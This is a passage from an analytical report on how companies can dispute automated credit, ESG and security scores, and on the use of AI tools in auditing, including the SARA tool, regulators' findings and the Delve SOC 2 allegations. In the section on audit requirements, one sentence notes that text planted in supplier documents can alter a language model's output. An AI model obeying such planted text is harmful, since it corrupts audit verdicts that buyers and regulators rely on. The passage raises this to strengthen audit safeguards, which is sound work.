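To qualify, the company must have corrected its conduct, complied fully with the penalty and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. Applying is free. Credit China should normally reply within ten working days, or 20 in a complicated case, and the authority gives reasons if it refuses. A company that submits false documents gets a new record for three years, during which it can't repair the old one. According to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, anyone in the world can look up that new record for free.

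A firm can clear its record faster through repair than by proving its innocence. Suppose an authority wrongly gives a factory a large fine of the "general" kind. The factory can pay, wait three months and have a clean record about two weeks later, while a lawsuit could easily take longer. A factory in a hurry therefore has a reason to declare that it has corrected a violation it never committed. It gets its contracts back, but the authority never learns that it fined the wrong company.

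The Measures treat companies in a court-approved restructuring more generously. The authority must temporarily hide their records within ten working days, and lift any restrictions that could stop the restructuring from working. If the restructuring fails, the records become visible again. China could offer the same temporary relief to a company with a strong case against its fine, but the Measures leave that decision to the court or the reviewing authority.

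China has stricter rules on how updates to a company's record spread. Private credit agencies that take data from Credit China must keep their copies consistent with it. If an agency updates its copies late and this harms a company, Credit China's operator can cut off the agency's access to the data and summon its managers. The State Council also expects agencies to recalculate their own grades after a company's credit record is repaired. These duties don't cover a customer who saved an old report.

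### Notice and complaints in the European Union

The EU's credit rating law requires an agency to notify a company at least one full working day before publishing the company's rating, and to give the main reasons so that the company can point out factual errors. The company can sue for damages if the agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and this affects the rating.

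But many firm scores fall outside this law. The consolidated text from the European Union (2024) excludes credit scores that relate to obligations from commercial or industrial relationships, and private ratings that one customer orders and nobody else receives. The payment score PAYDEX seems to fall under the first exclusion. A large buyer that commissions a confidential rating of a supplier can rely on the second, and the supplier would then have no right under this law to hear about the rating.

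The European Union's ESG ratings law (2024) is somewhat better for rated companies. A rater must notify a company at least two full working days before it first issues a rating. If the company asks, the rater must show it the data for free, including estimates, and say when it last updated them. This is useful because a company can easily spot a wrong estimate of its own injury rate. Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers* reports that more detailed rules on what raters must disclose to rated companies are now in force too.

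The law mentions notice only before the first rating, so a company may learn of a later downgrade when investors do. Raters can also withhold trade secrets, so a company could get a wrong figure corrected without finding out how much it had counted toward the rating.

After a rating comes out, the company can complain to the rater, which must investigate fairly and "in a timely manner". The law doesn't specify a number of days, but it does require raters to keep records for at least five years in a form that makes it possible to replicate each rating. These records would help a regulator or court settle a dispute, but a rater that lets a language model assign grades will struggle to comply if the developer withdraws the model.

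### Dun & Bradstreet and the FTC

The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets American consumers dispute an entry in their credit report, and the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. No such law covers companies' credit reports, a gap the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in 2023 when it ordered five business credit reporting companies to explain their practices. The FTC added that some owners learn their business has a credit report only when a supplier refuses them credit.

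Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a business that is refused a loan has the right to ask the lender for its reasons. The lender may answer that the business's credit score was too low, but the Act doesn't require the company that produced the score to correct it.

In January 2022 the FTC charged Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind PAYDEX, with unfair and deceptive practices. Its reports allegedly contained basic errors, even in some companies' names and addresses, and it had no reliable process for fixing them. When a company complained, Dun & Bradstreet often tried to sell it CreditBuilder, which cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. The service was supposed to let subscribers add good payment records to their files, but thousands of them couldn't add any.

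A rater that sells help with bad reports can earn more when its reports are bad, and this incentive is as troubling as the errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2022), which regulates consumer lending, made a similar point in a letter about the case. It also warned that refunding the subscriptions wouldn't compensate small businesses for lost loans and contracts.

Dun & Bradstreet settled, and the FTC made the settlement order final that April. The order gave companies a right to dispute what was in their files. National Law Review's *FTC Finalizes Order Against Leading Provider of Business Credit Reports* observes that the FTC used its general powers to impose the kind of remedies normally found in consumer credit cases. The order binds only Dun & Bradstreet, so it doesn't help a company with an error in another bureau's business report.

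#### The second case

The government went back to court in 2025. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes a fault that began to corrupt Dun & Bradstreet's payment data on 14 March 2022, three weeks before the order became final. By 14 August every update to one of its databases was failing. Dun & Bradstreet had moved the people who checked for such errors to other work, so it didn't notice until 7 September. In the meantime, some customers saw wrong PAYDEX scores. The fault also blocked 7,795 updates that businesses had submitted about their own payments.

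Dispute rights are a poor way to catch a fault like this, because only Dun & Bradstreet could see thousands of failures at once. Each business could see at most that its own score hadn't moved, which might have had an innocent explanation.

Most of the complaint concerns sales. Dun & Bradstreet accepted only 28% of the payment references that businesses submitted in 2021, 20% in 2022 and 19% in 2023, yet its agents often implied that submitting them would improve a score. One agent told a caller that she could dispute a wrong figure for free but that this wouldn't let her "truly impact" her file, then recommended the paid service. The government didn't allege that Dun & Bradstreet had ignored the new dispute procedure, so the case is weak evidence about how well that procedure works.

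Dun & Bradstreet settled again. It will pay a $2,063,000 penalty and about $2.8 million in refunds, on top of roughly $925,000 it had already refunded, according to the Justice Department's *Dun & Bradstreet to Pay $5.7M to Resolve Alleged Violations*.

#### What the order gives a company

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 January 2026 replaced the 2022 order. A business can see for free the information that Dun & Bradstreet reports about it, but not its scores. If it disputes an entry, Dun & Bradstreet must delete the entry or investigate. Disputes about a company's name, address or whether it is still operating should take seven business days, and those about payments, court judgments and other public records should take 14. Either period can double. If a payment record turns out to be wrong, or nobody can verify it, Dun & Bradstreet must correct or remove it.

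These deadlines are shorter than the consumer law's 30 days, but a company in trouble may not have that long. Under the order, Dun & Bradstreet could take 28 business days over a disputed payment and another four to update its products, 32 in all. Taylor & Sons went into administration 33 business days after its solicitor complained.

The order is weakest at correcting errors that have already spread. When Dun & Bradstreet deletes a false payment record, it must notify only the recent recipients of the report whom the business names. The business often doesn't know who they are, and the order doesn't require Dun & Bradstreet to tell it. The duty also covers only payment records, so if a report wrongly said that a company had closed, Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't have to notify anyone who had received it. Dun & Bradstreet also doesn't have to correct records held by its affiliates and partners,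 though it must pass the complaint on or say whom to contact.

Dun & Bradstreet must report itself to the FTC if it misses its update deadlines for more than 10% of the investigations requested in a month. This should reveal a general breakdown, but it won't help a company whose update is late in a month when Dun & Bradstreet stays within the 10% limit.

### Cybersecurity ratings

Cybersecurity raters are under no such order, but several have endorsed voluntary principles published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) lists 44 supporters, including BitSight, SecurityScorecard and large users of ratings such as JPMorgan Chase. Under the principles, any rated company, whether or not it is a customer, should be able to see its rating and the data that change it, challenge the rating and submit corrections. The rater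 should mark the rating as disputed until the challenge is settled. Raters should also warn customers before changing their methods.

On paper, the principles improve on the FTC's order by covering the rating itself and giving some relief during a dispute. But they contain no deadlines, and there is no outside body to hear an appeal. Companies told Forrester that disputing a rating was tedious and that the raters held all the power. This is unsurprising when the rater alone decides disputes. Forrester also said it hadn't seen a customer turn down a supplier specifically because of a poor rating, so the damage may be smaller than the complaints suggest.

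### Relief while the dispute runs

| | China's public records | EU law on ESG ratings | Dun & Bradstreet's order | Cybersecurity principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Firms can look themselves up | Two working days before the first rating | None | None |
| Access to data | Public records and own grade | Free on request | Free, except scores | Rating and relevant data |
| Reasons | If repair is refused | Method, except trade secrets | Not for scores | General method |
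| Correction | Usually seven working days | "Timely" | 7 or 14 business days, can double | No deadline |
| Independent review | Appeal or lawsuit against the penalty | None in the complaints rules | None in the dispute rules | None |
| Relief | Only if a court or reviewing authority grants it | Chance to object before the first rating | None | Rating marked as disputed |
| Spread | Credit agencies must update | None in the complaints rules | Some recipients the firm names | Not mentioned |

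All four systems offer some form of correction, but only the voluntary one has a general rule for what happens to a published score while a correction request is pending. There is a decent reason not to hide a bad record whenever a firm disputes it, since dangerous firms would then dispute everything.

Let q be the chance that the record is wrong, H the harm to the firm if a false record stays up, and D the harm to others if a true one is hidden. Hiding the record during the dispute does less harm on average when

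qH > (1 − q)D, or q > D / (H + D).

Suppose a false record of an unpaid bill would cost a supplier $80,000 in lost orders, and hiding a true one would cost the supplier's lenders $20,000. The rater should then hide the record if there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong. Now suppose the record is of a trucking company's fatal crash. If a false record would still cost the company $80,000, but hiding a true one would do $1 million of harm, the rater should hide it only if the chance that it is wrong is above about 93%.

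A rater can't know q exactly but can often make a sensible guess. A fine recorded with another company's registration number is very probably a mistake. A bare statement that the company disagrees is much weaker evidence of one. For cases in between, marking the record as disputed is a reasonable compromise, although a cautious buyer may avoid any supplier with such a mark.

### Rules that protect only people

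The EU's strongest rules on automated scoring are in its data protection law, the GDPR, which covers information about living people but not about companies as such. Article 22 limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

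The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. In 2023 it held that the credit scorer SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender relies heavily on that score. In 2025 it considered the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the rater claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the rater's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

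A company that loses a €10 million contract because of an automated score has no right under the GDPR to contest the score. A self-employed plumber does, as a sole trader. If she sets up a limited company, she keeps her rights over data about herself, such as her personal debts, but the company has no rights over data about its late deliveries. This is odd, since the score may affect her income just as much as before.

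The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between people and companies. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which subjects them to requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system that assesses only companies' creditworthiness isn't on the high-risk list. The European Commission's amendments, proposed in November 2025, would delay the high-risk rules but wouldn't extend the creditworthiness category to companies.

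The Act also bans social scoring, meaning AI that grades people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines say that scores of legal entities are in principle outside the ban. But the ban may apply, depending on the case, if a company's score combines evaluations of individuals, such as its employees, and directly affects those people.

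A European agency that used AI to grade companies by their pollution fines would therefore not break this ban. A score like Zhejiang's, which also deducts points when directors ignore court judgments, would be harder to classify, as would a supplier score built from employees' social media posts.

The argument for giving companies weaker rights than people rests mostly on privacy and dignity. It may justify letting raters collect more data about companies, but it doesn't justify denying companies an explanation or a correction. The ESG ratings law already gives companies some rights to both. Extending those rights to other company scores would be simpler than rewriting the GDPR to cover companies.

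### Do appeals favour firms with lawyers?

A common objection to stronger appeal rights is that large firms will use them and small firms won't. If contesting a score is expensive, this is correct. A firm will challenge an error when

pB > k,

where p is its chance of success, B is what a correction is worth and k is the cost of the challenge. In the earlier example of gaming, passing a threshold was worth $5,000 to a small firm and $500,000 to a large one. Suppose each has wrongly failed and has a 60% chance of winning. If a challenge costs $10,000 in legal fees, the small firm would spend that to gain $3,000 on average, so it gives up. The large firm expects to gain $300,000 and goes ahead. If an online form takes $200 of somebody's time, both will challenge.

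The objection is therefore a better reason to make appeals cheap than to do without them. Without a formal procedure, the large firm could still have its lawyers write to the rater, or threaten to take its business elsewhere. In its letter about Dun & Bradstreet, the CFPB stressed that small businesses lack this leverage. A free procedure that the rater has to follow gives them some of it.

Short deadlines can favour large firms too. A company with a sustainability department can check a new ESG rating in two working days, but a company whose owner handles ratings herself may not open the message in time. Raters could fix this by accepting late corrections on the same terms as timely ones.

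Taylor & Sons had a solicitor, but the solicitor couldn't retrieve the data that Companies House had already sold, and the High Court's judgment came six years later. A duty to notify everyone who had received the false report would probably have helped a medium-sized firm with anxious suppliers more than a better lawyer would have.

Even a free procedure for challenging scores biases them upward, because firms challenge only the errors that hurt them. Suppose there are 1,000 large firms and 1,000 small ones. In each group, 50 have an error that lowers their score by 20 points and another 50 have one that raises it by 20. The large firms get all their harmful errors corrected, and the small firms get ten of theirs corrected. The average score is now one point too high for large firms and 0.2 points too high for small ones. The averages are only 0.8 points apart, but 40 small firms still have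 scores that are 20 points too low, and 100 firms across both groups have scores that are 20 points too high and no reason to challenge them.

A rater can reduce this bias by checking some files at random and by treating each successful challenge as a sign that other files may contain the same error. The order against Dun & Bradstreet requires it to stop a corrected error from returning to the same company's file, but not to look for that error in other files. If our supplier's file lists another company's fines because their names are similar, the rater should also check its other suppliers with similar names, including those that have never complained.

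## AI tools for compliance and audit

A large part of an auditor's job is to look for errors that firms have no reason to challenge. Accounting firms now use language models for some of this work, and software companies sell tools that they say will get a firm through an audit faster.

### From a requirement to a verdict

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive comes with roughly 1,700 reporting requirements, and each company has to work out which apply to it. An auditor then looks for the passages in the company's report that address each requirement and judges whether they satisfy it. The company usually sends three to six versions of the report during an audit, and the auditor has to check each one.

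*SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira et al., 2026) describes an audit tool that runs inside Microsoft Word. PwC Germany, where two of the researchers work, uses it throughout its sustainability audits.

To check a draft report against a requirement to disclose the number and rate of accidents at work, a language model first sorts every paragraph, table and list item by topic. It then searches the passages on health and safety, plus any it could not clearly classify, for those that address the requirement. In the same step, it provisionally rates the requirement as fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled.

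The auditor sees the proposed passages beside the report, confirms or rejects each one, and adds any the model missed. SARA then recomputes the verdict from the confirmed passages alone. It splits the requirement into parts and quotes the text that satisfies each, so if the report gives the number of accidents but no rate, the auditor can see that the rate is missing. SARA also logs every action. When the company sends a new draft, the tool carries over the earlier decisions and flags only those whose passages have changed. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the final report.

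The researchers tested SARA on two companies' reports, in which experts had marked the right passages for 874 requirements. They compared it with giving the model the whole report each time and with using a search index to pick passages. All three methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Method | Proposed passages that were right | Relevant passages found | Cost for both reports | Time for both reports |
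|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | 42.2% | 68.0% | $52.90 | 10.3 minutes |
| Whole report | 44.2% | 70.2% | $126.20 | 12.9 minutes |
| SARA's topic filter | 48.6% | 70.6% | $19.60 | 7.5 minutes |

SARA's method is the cheapest, but even the most expensive method cost only about 14 cents per requirement, which is trivial compared with an auditor's salary. Accuracy matters more, but the improvement in accuracy is small and the evidence for it comes from two reports.

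If a requirement had ten relevant passages, SARA would find seven of them at these average rates, along with about seven irrelevant ones. An auditor can dismiss the irrelevant ones quickly, but the three missed passages are a more serious problem. If one of them is a footnote that excludes contractors from the accident figures, for example, the verdict will be too generous.

The experts had marked only passages, so the study doesn't measure how often SARA's verdicts are right. Hillebrand and colleagues plan to test this next. Even a correct verdict would show only that the report contains what the rules require. To find out whether the company really had 12 accidents, an auditor would have to check its accident log and insurance claims, or talk to its workers.

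### What audit regulators have found

The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) found that all six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. But in some cases they had no written policy for this testing, and only two recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. The others described them only in training and guidance material, where an auditor in a hurry may not look. Some firms also did not require central approval for tools that only a few audit teams used, and those teams had to check the tools themselves.

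The firms knew much less about what happened after approval. The FRC found "no formal monitoring" of how the tools affected audit quality, as Accountancy Age reported in *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). The firms mostly monitored how much staff used the tools, for licensing purposes, according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*.

This is a serious gap, because a tool can pass every test before approval and still make audits worse. Suppose auditors find 85% of the relevant passages on their own and a tool finds 70%. If the tool's misses are unrelated to theirs, auditors will find 95.5% when they keep reading and use the tool to catch what they miss, but only 70% if they stop reading and rely on it. Only monitoring can show which is happening.

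The FRC's review left out generative AI, the kind that includes language models. In March 2026 the FRC published guidance on it, which Barbour (2026) summarises in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*. The guidance covers tasks such as summarising board minutes and reading contracts, and leaves the human auditor fully responsible for the result. Barbour notes that the FRC didn't issue the guidance in response to any problems it had found. Since the firms weren't measuring how their existing tools affected quality, the absence of known problems isn't very reassuring.

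In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, has changed its rules on software that analyses a client's data. An auditor who uses such software to pick out unusual transactions must find out whether they point to errors and consider whether the client's data are reliable. The rules apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Most of the first audits under them will finish in 2027, so it is too early for inspections to show how well the rules work.

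The PCAOB's staff also asked audit firms about generative AI and reported the answers in July 2024. The firms said they used it mainly for research and administrative tasks, and that their own staff had to review its output. These answers are self-reported and now more than two years old.

### The Delve case

Two MIT students dropped out to found Delve in 2023. The company sells software that helps businesses prepare for security audits. In July 2025 it raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

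Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. Large buyers often insist on one before they sign a contract, so, like a score, it can determine whether a company can sell to them. The accountant has to choose the tests and reach the conclusions. If the company or its software supplier did this and the accountant only signed the report, it would be a self-assessment.

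Accountants were worried about this market before the accusations against Delve became widely known. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* described software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. Some refer their customers to small accounting firms, which may then sign large numbers of reports. One accountant complained that any five of these reports would differ only in the client's logo.

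#### The allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former customer of Delve published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long attack on the company. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that the audit firms it recommended signed them without doing real tests. DeepDelver also alleges that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

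Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them. All but one contained the same sentence about security software, and all but two contained the same grammatical mistake. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its business.

Of the 494 reports, 259 were "Type II", meaning the auditor is supposed to test whether the company's safeguards worked over a period of time. According to all 259, no security incident had occurred, no important staff or roles had changed and no customer had left, so the auditor couldn't test the safeguards for those events.

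#### The denial

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March. The table sets DeepDelver's claims beside the answers in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Question | DeepDelver alleges | Delve replies | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reached the conclusions? | Delve, in advance | Independent auditors, after their own tests | The auditors' working papers |
| Why are the reports so alike? | Delve copied one template | Companies adopt standard controls, and auditors supply the templates | Comparing the drafts with the signed reports |
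| Was evidence invented? | Customers accepted ready-made minutes and forms | These were starting points for customers to edit | Asking customers whether the meetings took place |
| Were the auditors independent? | They signed whatever Delve prepared | They are accredited, and customers can choose others | An outside review of the audit firms |

Delve's account explains much of the shared text, since companies that adopt the same safeguards will describe them in similar words. It explains the identical test results less well, because these are statements about what happened at each company. Even if every company had a 99% chance of having no important change of staff or roles during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each company's chance were 90%, the combined chance would be about one in 700 billion.

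But these were drafts, and Delve may have filled in standard results for the auditors to correct after doing their tests. That would be bad practice, because a tired auditor may leave the standard text in place, but it would not be the fraud that DeepDelver describes.

DeepDelver isn't a neutral witness either. The writer says their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies and kept quiet when Delve's software used those policies to give potential buyers false answers.

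#### What has been established

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering customers free repeat audits and halting any automation that interacts with auditors' work. He also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and called the stolen document "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

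Both sides agree that the spreadsheet came from Delve. Delve's first statement described the audit firms in its network as established and widely used. It now accepts, in effect, that some of them weren't good enough, but none of this proves fraud.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's other founder described this as "parting ways". In May, the lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti still referred to the accusations against Delve as allegations in *The Delve Scandal*.

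That month the AICPA, the American accountants' body that sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, addressed the wider problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that an audit firm breaks the standards if it doesn't adapt its audits to each client and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the signed reports match the leaked drafts, the audits were probably deficient, regardless of who wrote the text or what they intended.

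The AICPA tells reviewers who see warning signs to compare several of a firm's reports, often about five. This comparison would easily expose reports as similar as those in the leak. But if a firm copied only a fifth of its reports, a random sample of five would include two or more copies just 26% of the time. Software could compare all of the firm's reports at little cost.

#### How much of this concerns AI

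If DeepDelver is right, AI played very little part in Delve's product. Delve advertised AI agents, but DeepDelver describes a product in which customers mostly clicked through pre-filled forms and uploaded screenshots. Delve disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests. In any case, copying a template doesn't require AI, and accountants could sign reports without reading them long before language models existed.

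Both sides agree on one real use of AI. Delve's software answered about 70% of a security questionnaire from a prospective customer of DeepDelver's employer. Kaushik cites this as evidence that the AI works. DeepDelver objects that many of the answers were false, because the software took them from policies that the employer had adopted but never carried out. One answer referred to a 200-hour test of the employer's defences that never happened.

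The software had apparently read the policies correctly, but the documents were false. A better model would have given the same wrong answers, which makes this the most important part of the case for anyone building an AI auditor.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Firms usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies have. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

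The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new audit system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Factories in the new system had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

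Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of their airborne particle readings as above the legal limit. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%, so auditors were missing or hiding about 52 of every 59 violations. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests auditors had made them up.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once became more honest only at the factories in the new one. These firms clearly knew how to measure pollution, so their incentives had caused the false reports.

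The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so this evidence is much stronger than what most studies of auditing offer. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed. A buyer that adopts only the random re-checks can't count on the same improvement.

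#### Would it work for AI auditors?

The company that sells an AI audit has a financial interest in the result, even though the language model does not. If clients choose their AI auditor, a vendor can attract them by setting a low threshold or by instructing the model to give companies the benefit of the doubt. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool should weaken this incentive, as it did in Gujarat. These measures would do less to prevent honest mistakes, especially if most vendors used the same few models, which tend to make the same errors.

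Re-checks would work differently on AI tools than they did on Gujarat's auditors, who could have reported the truth and chose not to. The threat of a re-check changed the auditors' behaviour. It can give a vendor a reason to improve its model, but it can't make the model notice a footnote. A re-check also has to bring in new evidence, as it did in Gujarat, where engineers went back to the factories with instruments. A second model that reads the same false policy will probably agree with the first.

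The factories in Gujarat had reason to fear a regulator, but DeepDelver reports that quite a few large buyers never open the SOC 2 reports they ask for. A more honest report won't change a supplier's behaviour if nobody reads it.

Favouritism would be easier to detect in an AI auditor than in a human one. A regulator could give the AI the same file twice, labelled once as coming from a valuable client and once as coming from an unimportant one, and compare the verdicts. It took a two-year experiment to show that human auditors in Gujarat treated factories differently depending on who paid for the audit.

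### Six requirements and what they cost

Someone other than the firm should choose the auditor and pay the fee, so that the auditor has no reason to please the firm. The payer could be a regulator, or a group of buyers that collects the money from all their suppliers. Honest audits will often cost more. In Gujarat, the usual fee was often too low to pay for proper measurements. DeepDelver's employer bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 even as Delve added a second certification and a security test. Firms also lose the chance to pick an auditor who knows their industry, and whoever runs the pool of fees becomes a new target for capture.

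To detect false documents, an AI auditor needs evidence from outside the firm. It can compare a company's accident figures with its insurer's records, or its security policy with data taken directly from its computers. Good compliance software already helps with this by connecting to a client's systems, so nobody has to rely on screenshots. Documents can also mislead a model in ways that a human reader may not notice. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* that text planted in supplier documents can alter a model's output. Gathering outside evidence costs money and raises confidentiality problems, since an insurer won't hand over records without permission. New firms may have few outside records, and a careless auditor can match records to the wrong company.

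Random re-checks can catch mistakes that nobody reports, such as the footnote about contractors. The person doing the re-check should start from the evidence, without seeing which passages the model chose. The number of re-checks needed depends on how common errors are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick five to ten of their safeguards at random and see whether the evidence exists. If half of the evidence were missing, five picks would find at least one gap 97% of the time. But if only 2% of an AI auditor's verdicts were wrong, 50 re-checks would find an error 64% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 150. At $100 each, those 150 re-checks would cost $15,000, most of it spent confirming correct verdicts.

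An auditor who writes the conclusion before examining the evidence needs a record that nobody can alter afterwards, showing when each piece of evidence arrived, when the auditor examined it and when the conclusion appeared. Such a log would probably have settled the main dispute about Delve quickly. In *AI in Audit*, the FRC already expects auditors to document their AI tools on the audit file, but a description of a tool doesn't show the order in which things happened. Detailed records can leak, though, as Delve's spreadsheet did.

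An AI auditor also needs to be able to answer "unknown", or it will have to guess when evidence is missing. SARA's three verdicts don't include this option. That is reasonable for checking whether a report discloses something, since anything the report doesn't mention is undisclosed, but it would be a mistake for checking whether a safety procedure works. Allowing "unknown" makes more work for the people who have to follow up, and a buyer may treat it as a failure and drop a small supplier with few records. The answer is also easy to abuse. All 259 Type II reports in the Delve leak had the same safeguards marked as impossible to test. An auditor should therefore have to give a specific reason each time it answers "unknown", and buyers should see how often it does so.

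Finally, a person needs the authority and the time to reverse the AI's verdict. SARA gives auditors the authority, but their employer decides how much time they get. The two reports in the test had an average of 437 marked requirements. Reviewing that many takes about 36 hours at five minutes each, or less than four hours at 30 seconds each. If an audit firm allows only four hours, the review is mostly a formality, but allowing 36 gives up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

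An auditor's power to reverse a verdict can also make the result worse, because a client that can't argue with a model may pressure the auditor instead. The credit rating agency that overrode its own model for CDOs is an example of how overrides can go wrong. The log should therefore show who reversed each verdict and why, and the random re-checks should include these reversals.
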